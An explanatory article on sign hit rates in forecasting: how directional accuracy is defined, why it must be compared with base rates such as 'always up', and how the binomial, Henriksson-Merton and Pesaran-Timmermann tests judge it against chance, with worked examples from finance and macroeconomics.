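# Sign hit rates: what directional accuracy measures, how it is tested, and what it is worth

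## What is a sign hit rate?

A sign hit rate is the share of forecasts that get the direction of a change right. If an analyst predicts each month whether a share price will rise or fall, and is right in 53 months out of 100, the hit rate is 53%. Economists also call it directional accuracy, or mean directional accuracy, and use it to evaluate forecasts of share prices, exchange rates, inflation, economic growth and company revenues.

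To write it as a formula, let $y_t$ be the change that happened in period $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ the change that the forecaster predicted. An indicator, written $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$, equals one when the statement inside the braces is true and zero otherwise. Over $n$ periods the hit rate is the average of these indicators:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_t) = \operatorname{sign}(y_t)\}$$

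The same average appears in the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, as the first step of a test for directional skill. The test comes from Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, which treats directional forecasts as a table of counts.

### The two-by-two table

There are two possible forecasts and two possible outcomes, so each period belongs to one of four cells. For example, a forecaster might predict the direction in each of 1,000 periods, of which 540 turn out to be rises and 460 falls.

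| | Outcome: rise | Outcome: fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: "up" | 335 | 265 | 600 |
| Forecast: "down" | 205 | 195 | 400 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The forecaster said "up" 600 times and was right 335 times, and said "down" 400 times and was right 195 times. That makes 530 correct calls out of 1,000, a hit rate of 53%. The 470 errors were 265 "up" calls before a fall and 205 "down" calls before a rise.

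The 53% hit rate combines "up" calls, which were right 56% of the time, with "down" calls, which were right 49% of the time. Calling "up" every time would have done slightly better, at 54%.

### What counts as "up"

Two people can apply the same formula to the same data and get different hit rates, because the formula doesn't specify which variable's change $y_t$ measures or the baseline for that change.

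The simplest choice is the change in a level. Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026), in *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, count an outcome as a rise if the exchange rate is higher some hours later. For shares and bonds the usual quantity is the return, the percentage gain or loss over a period, including any dividends or interest. A share that falls 1% in price but pays a 1.5% dividend in the same month has a positive return. A stricter choice is the excess return, which is the return above a riskless rate such as that on Treasury bills. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) tests forecasts with a rule that holds the share index when the predicted excess return is positive and the riskless asset when it is negative. If shares return 0.2% in a month when bills pay 0.4%, a forecast of "up" is a hit on the return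 and a miss on the excess return.

Forecasters of company results and economic releases often measure direction relative to other people's expectations. Van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, score a revenue forecast as a hit when the forecast and the actual figure fall on the same side of the analysts' consensus. This can reward the less accurate forecast. If the consensus is $100 million and the company reports $101 million, a forecast of $104 million is a hit, although it is $3 million out, and a forecast of $99 million is a miss, although it is only $2 million out. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, use the consensus of professional economists in the same way to judge language models' forecasts of US economic releases. A single model got the direction of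 the surprise right on 38% of releases, and a team of agents built on the same model got it right on 54%.

Definitions also differ in the starting point they use for the forecast's direction. Most measure both the forecast and the outcome from the last known value. *Directional Metrics*, from the Python toolkit ds_utils, does this by default but lets the user supply a different baseline. yohou's *MeanDirectionalAccuracy* instead compares each forecast with the previous forecast. The two rules can disagree. Suppose yesterday's forecast was 103 and the actual price was 100, while today's forecast is 102 and the actual price is 101. Under the first rule, today's forecast is correct because both it and today's price are above 100. Under the second, it is wrong because the forecast fell from 103 to 102 while the price rose.

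The horizon matters at least as much. Over a long enough period, a steady upward drift outweighs the noise, and nearly every change is a rise. *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026) reports a model of share returns with a hit rate of 97.6% at a 365-day horizon. The sample comes from the rising market after 2010, and the figure largely reflects how rarely those shares lost money over a whole year.

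Software packages differ in how they treat periods of no change. In statsmodels a value is "up" only if it is above zero, so an unchanged outcome counts as a fall and a forecast of exactly zero counts as a "down". In yohou a zero matches only another zero. By default ds_utils drops unchanged outcomes, but the user can choose to count them as errors, or as correct only when the forecast was also for no change. The choice of rule can change the hit rate by about one percentage point. Suppose that 20 of the 460 falls in the table were periods of no change, and that the forecaster had said "down" in eight of them. Counting them as falls leaves the hit rate at 53.0%. Dropping them gives 522 correct calls out of 980, or 53.3%, and counting them all as errors gives 522 out of 1,000, or 52.2%.

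Some data sets contain many zeros by construction. Kodeih and colleagues place the US dollar's rate against the Canadian dollar on a continuous hourly grid, and fill missing hours, weekend closures included, with the last available rate. Currency markets close for about two days in seven, so at a one-hour horizon more than a quarter of the changes could be exactly zero, and under their definition each of those is "not up". (The running example has no such periods, so every outcome in it is either a rise or a fall.)

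Zeros are also a problem for the random walk, a benchmark in many studies, because it forecasts that tomorrow's value will equal today's. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, treats it as making no directional call. *EXFormer* (2025), which presents a neural network for exchange-rate returns, reports a hit rate of about 49.9% for the random walk on the euro against the dollar. A random walk can have a hit rate like that only if someone has chosen how to turn "no change" into a direction or has added a drift.

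### Hit rates in three fields

In a typical case for asset returns, Cheung adapted TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on a large collection of time series, to companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American shares. On companies kept out of the training data, the adapted model predicted the direction correctly 64.1% of the time over 128 trading days, or about six months. Always predicting a rise would have been correct slightly more often.

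The *EXFormer* paper reports hit rates between 53.7% and 56.0% for the pound against the dollar, in the four of its five set-ups where the network outperformed the competing methods. The largest of the t-statistics it gives for these hit rates is 1.44. A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate from a limited sample and the value an unlimited sample would give. For example, a hit rate of 53% over 1,000 independent periods has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Researchers commonly require a t-statistic of about two before they rule out luck, so even the best of the *EXFormer* results falls short.

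Macroeconomic forecasts can score much higher. *Directional Forecasts of GDP and Inflation* (Sinclair, Stekler and Kitzinger, 2007) examined forecasts that US Federal Reserve staff prepared between 1966 and 1997. Forecasts made in the last month of a quarter were right about whether the economy was growing or shrinking that quarter in 128 of 139 cases, a hit rate of 92%. (The 128 are 113 expansions and 15 contractions, with growth of exactly zero counted as a contraction.) For inflation, direction meant whether the inflation rate had gone up or down, since prices themselves rise in almost every quarter and predicting that they will rise takes little skill. On this harder question, the staff's forecasts from the same point in the quarter were right about 78% of the time, going by the counts in the joint table for growth and inflation. Because the two hit rates use different definitions of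 direction, comparing them shows little about which variable the staff understood better.

### What the measure leaves out

Christoffersen and Diebold (2003), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, split a return into two factors, its sign and its absolute size. A hit rate depends only on the sign. It ignores volatility, the standard deviation of returns, so a quiet day and a crash each count as one period.

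So the 53% in the running example can describe quite different records. If the moves averaged 0.8% in the 530 periods that the forecaster called correctly and 1.0% in the other 470, the forecaster was right about less than half of the total movement. Dividing the sum of the absolute moves on the correct calls by the sum of all absolute moves gives 47.4%. Zhao and colleagues use this magnitude-weighted hit rate. The *directional accuracy measures* in fabletools, a forecasting package for R, include a related "directional value" beside the plain hit rate.

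The hit rate also does not depend on the size of the forecast. *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a teaching case from The Economics Network, gives the example of a variable that has risen by 0.5 units in every period. Forecast A predicts a fall of 0.5 each time, and forecast B a rise of 100.5. A is off by one unit and B by a hundred, yet A has a hit rate of zero and B a hit rate of 100%. The case also includes two artificial sets of 100 forecasts. The first had a mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) of about 11 and no detectable skill at predicting direction. The second had a mean squared error of more than 44,000 but predicted direction far better than would be expected by chance.

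Most measures of accuracy would rank those forecasts in the opposite order. The most common in finance is R-squared, the share of the variance of outcomes that a forecast explains. It equals one for a perfect forecast and zero for one that does no better than the average outcome, and on new data it is negative if the forecast does worse than that. R-squared depends on the distance between forecast and outcome, while the hit rate depends on whether they have the same sign, so calculating one from the other requires further assumptions.

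A sign hit rate also ignores how confident each forecast was. The models of Kodeih and colleagues first estimate the probability of a rise, then use a threshold to turn it into a call. If the threshold is one half, a 51% chance and a 95% chance both become "up" and count equally as hits if the rate rises. A forecaster who is nearly certain on 100 days and guessing on the other 900 may have the same hit rate as one who is slightly informed every day, but a user who knew which days were which would treat the two very differently.

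### Why people use it anyway

The hit rate is easy to understand. Unlike a mean squared error, "right 53 times in 100" has no units and makes sense without training in statistics. Van Eijk and Ghosh quote AKAnomics, a company that sells revenue estimates, as calling the hit rate its favourite way to express confidence in its estimates. AKAnomics reports an average hit rate of 66% but doesn't disclose its method or the companies covered, so readers can't check the figure.

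A few extreme values also can't easily dominate a hit rate. In squared error, one miss of 20 points weighs as much as 400 misses of one point. In a hit rate over 1,000 periods, no single period can move the result by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2009), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, recommend directional measures partly because they are robust to outlying forecasts, though they want the measure to account for the size of the realised move as well. When Zhao and colleagues ranked language models by summed relative errors across sixteen economic indicators, dropping each model's single worst event changed the order. They also found that a forecaster can score well on squared error by predicting only small surprises. Two of their four models did so, but did worse than a coin flip on direction.

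The strongest reason to measure direction is that many decisions have only two sides. In Christoffersen and Diebold's example, a trader who expects the dollar to rise against the yen sells yen for dollars. If the direction is right, the trader may profit whatever the size of the move, once interest and other costs are paid. Company results can work similarly. Van Eijk and Ghosh cite research in which missing the analysts' consensus by even a small amount led to disproportionately large falls in the share price. An investor who switches between shares and Treasury bills needs to know only which will do better.

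Investors usually judge such a rule by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that beats the riskless rate by 6% a year, with a standard deviation of 15%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. This calculation doesn't use the hit rate, so a forecaster who is right 53% of the time may have a high Sharpe ratio, or a negative one if the wrong calls fall on the largest moves.

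## What hit rate does a forecaster with no skill get?

A forecaster whose calls have nothing to do with the outcomes gets 50%, the usual answer, only if rises and falls are equally common or half the calls are "up". The running example meets neither condition, since 54% of its periods were rises and 60% of its calls were "up".

The share of rises is the base rate, which is also the hit rate of someone who always predicts "up". In the example, the base rate is 54% and the forecaster's hit rate is 53%, so the excess hit rate (the hit rate minus the base rate) is minus one percentage point.

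Another benchmark keeps the forecaster's own mix of calls. Suppose the forecaster had scattered the 600 "up" calls and 400 "down" calls at random over the 1,000 periods. "Up" would have met a rise in 0.60 × 0.54 = 32.4% of periods, and "down" would have met a fall in 0.40 × 0.46 = 18.4%. The sum, 50.8%, is the independence hit rate. With $p$ for the share of "up" calls and $q$ for the base rate, the formula is

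$$H_{\text{ind}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

So the forecaster's hit rate is 2.2 points higher than random scattering would give, but one point lower than that of "always up". The forecaster and "always up" differ only in the 400 periods when the forecaster said "down". Those periods had 195 falls and 205 rises, so the forecaster got 10 fewer hits than "always up". The "down" calls did contain some information, as 48.75% of them preceded a fall when falls made up only 46% of all periods. But they would have had to be right more than half the time to beat saying "up".

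If falls are more common than rises, the constant forecast to beat is "always down". Kodeih and colleagues allow for this by comparing their exchange-rate models with a rule that always predicts the more frequent direction, and with one that repeats the last observed direction. The first rule can be a little unfair to the models, because the more frequent direction of a currency pair may be obvious only afterwards, whereas anyone could have decided in advance to bet on shares rising.

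### The stopped clock

Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance*, studied forecasters who predict whether the share market will beat a riskless asset, but not by how much. They considered one who always predicts that it will. If the market usually does, this forecaster's hit rate is well above one half, even though the forecasts are useless.

Their alternative is to add the share of rises called correctly to the share of falls called correctly. A forecaster without information says "up" equally often before rises and before falls. One who says "up" 60% of the time correctly calls 60% of the rises and 40% of the falls, so the two shares sum to one. Any other frequency gives the same sum, including always saying "up", which gives 100% and 0%. Such a forecast gives an investor no reason to change their estimate of the coming return, so the investor would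 pay nothing for it.

A perfect forecaster has a sum of two, and one who is always wrong has a sum of zero. But anyone who knows that a forecaster is always wrong can do the opposite and always be right. Henriksson and Merton therefore argue that even forecasts with a sum below one can have value, provided the user knows they are perverse. If the user takes the forecasts at face value, the sum must exceed one for them to have value.

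The hit rate is an average of the same two shares, weighted by how common rises and falls are. A hit rate above one half is not sufficient for value, because in a rising market the weight on rises is large and "always up" catches all of them. A forecast can also have value with a hit rate below one half. Suppose a market rises in 800 periods out of 1,000, and a forecaster is right on 300 of 310 "up" calls and 190 of 690 "down" calls. The hit rate is 49%, but the forecaster has caught 37.5% of the rises and 95% of the falls, a sum of 1.325. After an "up" call the chance of a fall is about 3%, compared with 20% overall, which an investor would want to know.

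This argument assumes that the chance of a correct call depends on the direction of the market's move, not its size. If a forecaster tends to be right about small moves and wrong about large ones, the sum can exceed one even though trading on the forecasts loses money.

### Three corrected measures

The timing score is Henriksson and Merton's sum minus one. In the running example, the forecaster caught 335 of 540 rises (62.0%) and 195 of 460 falls (42.4%), so the timing score is 0.044. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares, 52.2%. It contains the same information as the timing score, but on a scale where 50% means no skill. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between calls and outcomes, with "up" calls and rises counted as one and "down" calls and falls as zero. Here it is 0.045.

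All three start from the same quantity, the surplus of correct "up" calls over chance. "Up" calls coincided with rises in 33.5% of periods, and placing the same number of "up" calls at random would have given 32.4%, so the surplus is 0.011. The timing score divides this by $q(1-q)$, or 0.248, which corrects for the mix of rises and falls. The Matthews correlation divides it by $\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$, or 0.244, which also corrects for the mix of "up" and "down" calls.

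The second correction matters little in the example but a lot for a forecaster who rarely says "down". In the table below, the last column shows a forecaster who says "down" ten times over the same 1,000 periods and is right every time.

| | Running example | Always "up" | Ten "down" calls, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 53.0% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Excess hit rate | −1.0 points | 0 | +1.0 points |
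| Timing score | 0.044 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.2% | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.045 | undefined | 0.109 |

The rare caller beats "always up" on hit rate and the running forecaster does not, but the running forecaster has twice the timing score. The rare caller's 10 "down" calls are all correct, which raises its Matthews correlation, but they catch only 10 of the 460 falls. The rare caller's record is better for a user who needs reliable warnings, and the running forecaster's is better for one who wants to avoid most of the falls.

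Real forecasts show the same disagreement. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, tested several models on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, over roughly 800 trading days to March 2024. Always calling "up" was right 52.57% of the time. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, was right 52.82% of the time, or on two more days. It correctly predicted only 25% of the rises but about 84% of the falls (calculated from Chen's figures), for a timing score of 0.086.

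Even "always up" may be too weak a benchmark for Chen's task. The models forecast whether the day's closing price will be above the previous day's, and their inputs include the opening price, which already reflects the overnight part of the move. A rule that predicted the direction of the overnight move might do well, but Chen's baselines do not include one. The overnight move may account for some of the 71.09% hit rate of the best model in the comparison, a logistic regression.

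### An apparent accuracy of 80%

Cheung's July 2026 study of TimesFM began with doubts about a high hit rate. An early adapted version of the model had a hit rate of 77.8%, but later versions, each trained on a single industry sector, dropped towards 50%. The early evaluation had implicitly compared the model with a coin toss, and it used only about 45 forecast windows, so the 77.8% amounts to 35 correct calls.

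Cheung recreated the conditions with a much larger set of companies, training the model on prices from the rising market of 2014 to 2023 and testing it on other companies' prices from 2024 to 2026. At a horizon of 128 trading days, "always up" was right 70.4% of the time and the model 62.6%. At 8, 32 and 64 days, the model trailed by 10 to 13 percentage points.

The main experiment used daily prices from 2005 to the start of 2026 for two sets of companies. The NASDAQ-100 set had 100 companies, 41 of them in technology, and the S&P 500 set had 501 shares spread more evenly over eleven sectors. Cheung kept about a fifth of each set out of training. The test was "walk-forward", meaning the model always trained on earlier data than it forecast. The three rounds, or folds, had test periods of 2020–2022, 2022–2024 and 2024–2026. In each fold, the model trained on data from 2005 onwards, and Cheung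 used the last stretch before the test period to decide when to stop training.

The table gives the excess hit rates for the held-out companies, in percentage points, averaged over the three folds. "Original" is TimesFM as Google released it, and "adapted" is the version Cheung trained on all sectors together.

| Horizon (trading days) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
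| NASDAQ-100, adapted | +3.6 | +6.1 | −2.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −8.1 |
| NASDAQ-100, original | −4.7 | −0.7 | −5.3 | −1.7 | −6.2 | −1.1 | −15.1 |
| S&P 500, adapted | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| S&P 500, original | −2.4 | −2.2 | −7.4 | −2.8 | −8.0 | −5.9 | −12.5 |

The original model never matched the hit rate of always predicting "up". The adapted model was sometimes ahead, but the margin of error on the difference included zero at every horizon. Cheung also tried training a separate version for each sector of the S&P 500, which gave worse results, probably because each version had less data to learn from. Adaptation reduced the average error of the price forecasts, from 16.31 to 15.15 on the S&P 500, but gave no reliable advantage in predicting direction.

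Both sets contain only current members of the indices, so companies that failed or dropped out before 2026 are missing. This survivorship bias raises the base rate, so "always up" was probably harder to beat than it would have been for an investor choosing shares at the time. Cheung also trained each model with a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. The 128-day results are the least certain. On the S&P 500, the three folds had only 5, 5 and 20 discordant pairs (periods in which exactly one of the two compared forecasts had the right sign), and Cheung makes no claim of statistical significance at that horizon.

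A negative excess hit rate also doesn't prove that a model has no information, as the running example shows. But Cheung's results do rule out the original reading of the 80%, because a rule that uses no data does about as well.

### Why long horizons make it worse

Over $h$ periods, an upward drift adds up in proportion to $h$, while independent random moves add up only in proportion to $\sqrt{h}$. If the moves are roughly normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ per period, the base rate is

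$$q_h = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{h}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With any positive drift, it climbs towards 100%.

Fama and French (2018), in *Volatility Lessons*, measured how fast this happens for US shares. Between 1963 and 2016 the market beat one-month Treasury bills by an average of 0.51% a month, with a standard deviation of 4.42%. They simulated longer periods by drawing months at random from that record. The table shows how often shares beat bills. The figures come from CXO Advisory's *Equity Risk Premium and Investment Horizon* and, for 10 and 20 years, from Cambridge Associates' *Investment Publications Highlights 1Q19* (2019). The last column applies the formula, with $\mu$ lowered to 0.41% because volatility reduces compound growth.

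| Horizon | Shares ahead of bills, simulated | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 58.7% | 53.7% |
| 3 years | 71.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 years | 76.6% | 76.5% |
| 10 years | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| 20 years | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| 30 years | 95.9% | 96.2% |

The formula gives too low a figure for single months because a few large falls pull down the average return, while most months bring modest gains. Even at a one-month horizon, someone forecasting whether shares will beat bills would have needed a hit rate of almost 59% to match a constant forecast of "up" over this period.

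In *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*, which covers 14 US shares, the base rate was 59.9% at 30 trading days, 72.4% at 90, 91.2% at 252 and 97.8% at 365. The model's hit rate was lower at every horizon, at 57.0%, 64.4%, 84.9% and 97.6% respectively. The long forecast windows also overlap heavily, so there are far fewer independent observations than forecasts.

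One of the paper's simpler models, a standalone neural network, had a hit rate of 40.1% at 30 days. The paper describes this as below random chance, but it is exactly the proportion of falls, so a forecaster who always predicted a fall would get the same score. For 12 of the 14 companies, the network's hit rate and that of a second simple model add up to exactly 100%, as would happen if one model always predicted a fall for those companies and the other always predicted a rise.

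### Economic growth and trending prices

Economies grow in most quarters, so a forecaster who always predicts growth will usually be right, even at short horizons. In the data that Sinclair and colleagues used, US growth was positive in 118 of 139 cases. Always predicting growth would have been right 84.9% of the time, compared with 92% for the Federal Reserve staff's end-of-quarter forecasts. The staff did better because they recognised 15 of the 21 cases in which the economy did not grow, and their timing score was 0.67.

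The inflation rate rose almost as often as it fell. The staff predicted its direction correctly 78% of the time, about 27 points better than the best constant call, compared with seven points for growth. But the timing score was lower for inflation, at 0.57, than for growth. The margin for growth is small partly because a constant call makes few errors there, which leaves little room for improvement.

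Forecasters who nearly always predict growth can have a good hit rate while missing almost every downturn. Kakar, in *Does a wider distribution of forecasts predict negative GDP growth?*, cites International Monetary Fund research on 63 countries in which economists failed to predict 148 of 153 recessions. They caught only 5, about 3%, so their timing score for recessions could not have been above 0.03, even with no false alarms.

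Ash, Smyth and Heravi (1998), in *Are OECD forecasts rational and useful?*, compared the signs of 14,184 pairs of forecasts and outcomes for the G7 economies. The forecasts were generally useful six months ahead. At 12 or 18 months, with very few exceptions, they were no better than always predicting the same direction.

One remedy is to forecast whether growth will speed up or slow down. Ashiya (2006), in *Are 16-Months-Ahead Forecasts Useful?*, evaluated the forecasts of 37 Japanese institutions this way. Japan's economy grew in 18 of the 22 fiscal years from 1981 to 2002, according to the first official figures, but growth accelerated in only 12 of the 22, so the base rate fell from 82% to 55%. The average hit rate was 59.9% when Ashiya compared each institution's forecast for the next year with the current year's actual growth rate, which the institutions did not yet know. It rose to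 75.4% when the comparison was with the institution's own forecast for the current year.

Prices with a trend raise the same difficulty. McIntosh and Dorfman (1991), in *Qualitative Forecast Evaluation*, imagine a price that goes up, up, down, up, up, down, and so on. Always predicting a rise is right two times out of three, although it contains almost no information about the price. They also re-examined seven sets of forecasts of US hog prices, over a stretch with eight rises and four falls. "Always up" would have scored 8 out of 12, or 66.7%. (They give 75%, which doesn't match their own count.)

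An expert and an econometric model also scored 66.7%. The model predicted six of the eight rises and two of the four falls, for a timing score of 0.25. The expert predicted four of the rises and all four falls, for a timing score of 0.5. With only twelve outcomes, the difference in timing scores could easily be luck.

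## How is a hit rate tested against chance?

Statisticians test a hit rate by assuming that the forecaster has no skill (the null hypothesis) and calculating the probability that chance alone would produce a record at least as good (the p-value). Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. Tests of hit rates differ in how they define "no skill", and they give different results for the forecaster in the running example, who was right in 530 out of 1,000 periods.

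### The binomial test

The simplest test treats every forecast as a coin toss. In 1,000 tosses, a coin would make 500 correct calls on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or 15.8. The forecaster made 530, so the z-statistic (the distance from the expected value in standard deviations) is 30 / 15.8 = 1.90. A z-statistic at least that high would occur by chance about 2.9% of the time, so the forecaster passes a one-sided test at the 5% level.

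Always forecasting "up" passes the test more easily, with 540 correct calls, a z-statistic of 2.53 and a p-value of 0.6%. The test can therefore reject the hypothesis of a 50% hit rate even when the forecasts contain no information.

According to Henriksson and Merton, the binomial test is legitimate only if there is strong reason to believe that the forecaster is equally good at calling rises and falls. Otherwise it tests two hypotheses at once, that the forecaster has no skill and that the two success rates are equal, and a rejection may mean only that the rates differ. In the running example they are far apart, at 62.0% and 42.4%.

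### Henriksson and Merton's test

Henriksson and Merton's own test takes the number of falls and the number of "down" calls as given and checks whether falls and "down" calls coincide more often than chance would predict. The probability that an uninformed forecaster says "down" is unknown, but it is the same before falls as before rises, so it cancels out once the total number of "down" calls is fixed. The number of correct "down" calls then follows the same distribution as the number of balls marked "fall" in a blind draw of 400 from an urn of 1,000, of which 460 are marked "fall".

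With $F$ falls, $R$ rises and $D$ "down" calls in $n$ periods, the probability that exactly $k$ of the "down" calls are correct is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{F}{k}\binom{R}{D-k}}{\binom{n}{D}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, and statisticians know the procedure as Fisher's exact test. In large samples a normal distribution with the same mean and variance comes very close to it:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{DF}{n}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{D\,F\,R\,(n-D)}{n^2(n-1)}$$

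In the example, the mean is 184 correct "down" calls and the standard deviation is 7.7. The forecaster got 195, which gives a z-statistic of 1.42 and a p-value of about 8%. To reach the 5% level with the same mix of calls, the forecaster would have needed 198, which would have meant a hit rate of 53.6%.

These p-values are one-sided, so they count results at least as good as the forecaster's but not results equally far below chance. Henriksson and Merton defend this choice by arguing that someone talented enough to produce informative forecasts would surely notice if the forecasts were systematically backwards, so an unusually poor record is probably bad luck. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 15%.

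### The Pesaran-Timmermann test

The test that Pesaran and Timmermann proposed in 1992 compares the hit rate $H$ with the independence hit rate $H_{\text{ind}}$:

$$PT = \frac{H - H_{\text{ind}}}{\sqrt{V(H) - V(H_{\text{ind}})}}$$

If the forecaster has no skill, $PT$ follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The first variance is that of a share of $n$ independent trials, each with a probability $H_{\text{ind}}$ of success:

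$$V(H) = \frac{H_{\text{ind}}(1-H_{\text{ind}})}{n}$$

The second arises because $H_{\text{ind}}$ is itself an estimate. It depends on the share of "up" calls $p$ and the base rate $q$, and both would come out slightly differently in another sample. If $p$ is off by a small amount $e$, and $q$ by $f$, then $H_{\text{ind}}$ is off by $(2q-1)e + (2p-1)f + 2ef$. The variances of the three pieces add up to

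$$V(H_{\text{ind}}) = \frac{(2q-1)^2p(1-p) + (2p-1)^2q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{4pq(1-p)(1-q)}{n^2}$$

The formula subtracts this variance because the two hit rates rise and fall together. For a forecaster who leans towards "up", a sample that happens to contain more rises raises both. If the two were independent, their variances would add. Under the null hypothesis, however, their covariance equals $V(H_{\text{ind}})$, so the variance of the difference is $V(H) + V(H_{\text{ind}}) - 2V(H_{\text{ind}}) = V(H) - V(H_{\text{ind}})$.

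In the running example, $H - H_{\text{ind}}$ is 0.530 − 0.508 = 0.022. The variance of the hit rate is 0.0002499 and that of the independence hit rate is 0.0000117, so the standard error is 0.0154 and the statistic is 1.425. The p-value is 7.7%, nearly the same as in Henriksson and Merton's test.

The binomial test gave a different answer because it counted all three percentage points above 50% as skill, including 0.8 points that came from the mix of calls alone. The standard errors are nearly the same (1.58 points against 1.54), so removing those 0.8 points accounts for almost all of the drop in the test statistic from 1.90 to 1.42.

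Some software, including statsmodels, omits the last term in the second variance, the one divided by $n^2$. The Python function in *Directional Accuracy Score and Pesaran-Timmermann test in Python* keeps it. With 1,000 periods the omission changes only the fourth digit of the statistic. With few periods it matters more, and so does the kind of p-value a program reports. The Python page applies its function to 15 made-up observations, 11 of them with correct signs, and gets a statistic of 1.97 and a one-sided p-value of 2.5%. On the same data the statsmodels formula gives 1.90, and the package's default two-sided p-value is 5.7%. A researcher could therefore find significance in one program and not in the other. Henriksson and Merton's exact probability for these observations is 8.4%, which suggests that the normal approximation used by both programs is not very reliable in so small a sample.

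### One number behind several tests

The algebra simplifies. The difference between the two variances is $4p(1-p)q(1-q)$ divided by $n$, apart from a factor of $(n-1)/n$, and as a result

$$PT \approx \sqrt{n} \times \text{Matthews correlation}$$

In the example this is 31.6 × 0.045, or 1.42. Henriksson and Merton's z-statistic is the same correlation times $\sqrt{n-1}$, so the two tests can differ noticeably only when the sample is too small for the normal approximation to hold.

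The chi-squared test of independence, the standard test for tables of counts, also belongs to this family. It adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts and those expected under independence, each divided by the expected count. For a two-by-two table the result is $n$ times the squared Matthews correlation, here 2.03, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Squaring removes the correlation's sign, so the test is two-sided and would reject independence as readily for a forecaster who is wrong more often than chance as for a skilled one.

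With more than two categories the tests can give different results, because the 1992 Pesaran-Timmermann test uses only the correct calls and chi-squared uses every cell. Suppose that "down", "unchanged" and "up" are equally common, both as forecasts and as outcomes, and that each forecast is right a third of the time. When the forecast is wrong, "up" is always followed by "unchanged", "unchanged" by "down", and "down" by "up". The hit rate is one third, the same as chance, so the Pesaran-Timmermann test finds no evidence of predictive value. But a fall never follows an "up" call, and a chi-squared test would detect that with few observations.

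The two-by-two case is also a regression. Keep the zero-and-one coding of the Matthews correlation and regress the outcome on the call. In the running example the fitted line is

$$\text{rise} = 0.5125 + 0.0458 \times \text{"up" call}$$

Rises followed 51.25% of "down" calls and 55.83% of "up" calls. The t-statistic on the slope is again 1.42. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, prove that this t-test and their 1992 test are equivalent in large samples. Anatolyev and Kosenok, in *Tests in contingency tables as regression tests*, extend the equivalence to tables of any size, where the chi-squared test becomes a joint test that every slope in a set of regressions is zero.

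Breen, Glosten and Jagannathan (1989) reversed the regression, regressing the call on the outcome. The slope is then the timing score, 0.044, and the t-statistic is unchanged. Cumby and Modest (1987) replaced the zero-or-one outcome with the actual return, so that the slope measures how much higher returns are after "up" calls than after "down" calls. This slope can be negative even when the forecaster correctly calls more rises and falls than chance would predict. With the move sizes used earlier (0.8% on correct calls and 1.0% on wrong ones), for example, the average return was 0.005% after "up" calls and 0.12% after "down" calls.

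Using the size of returns can also make a test better at detecting skill. *Are financial returns really predictable out-of-sample?*, by Liu, Bu and colleagues, compares the 1992 directional test with a profit test by Anatolyev and Gerko (2005). The profit test checks whether trading on the forecasts earns more than random trades with the same proportions of buys and sells. The paper simulated slightly predictable returns, with each return carrying over about an eighth of the one before. In series of 1,000 returns, the profit test detected the predictability 40% of the time and the directional test 29% of the time, both at the 5% level. Even with about 900 forecasts, the directional test missed real predictability in most samples, so a p-value of 8% is weak evidence that a forecaster has no skill.

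### Forecasters who rarely or never say "down"

The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic is undefined for a forecast that is always "up". When $p$ equals one, the hit rate and the independence hit rate both equal the base rate, so the numerator is zero. The two variances in the denominator are also equal, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The regression has no slope to estimate because the call never varies. The statistic is also undefined if every outcome has the same sign, as can happen with long horizons in a rising market.

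The test compares what happened after "up" calls with what happened after "down" calls, so it cannot be applied to a forecaster who has never called "down". A model that predicts "up" for every one-year period may have a hit rate of 90%, but no test of this kind can assign it a p-value.

The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic can be computed for a forecaster who says "down" only a few times, but it is often misleading. Suppose someone says "down" three times in the example's 1,000 periods and is right each time. The statistic is 1.88, which gives a p-value of 3%, but the exact probability of drawing three falls in a row from the urn is 9.7%. Henriksson and Merton warn that the normal approximation is poor when the number of "down" calls is far from half the total, even in quite large samples, but the exact calculation is easy in those cases.

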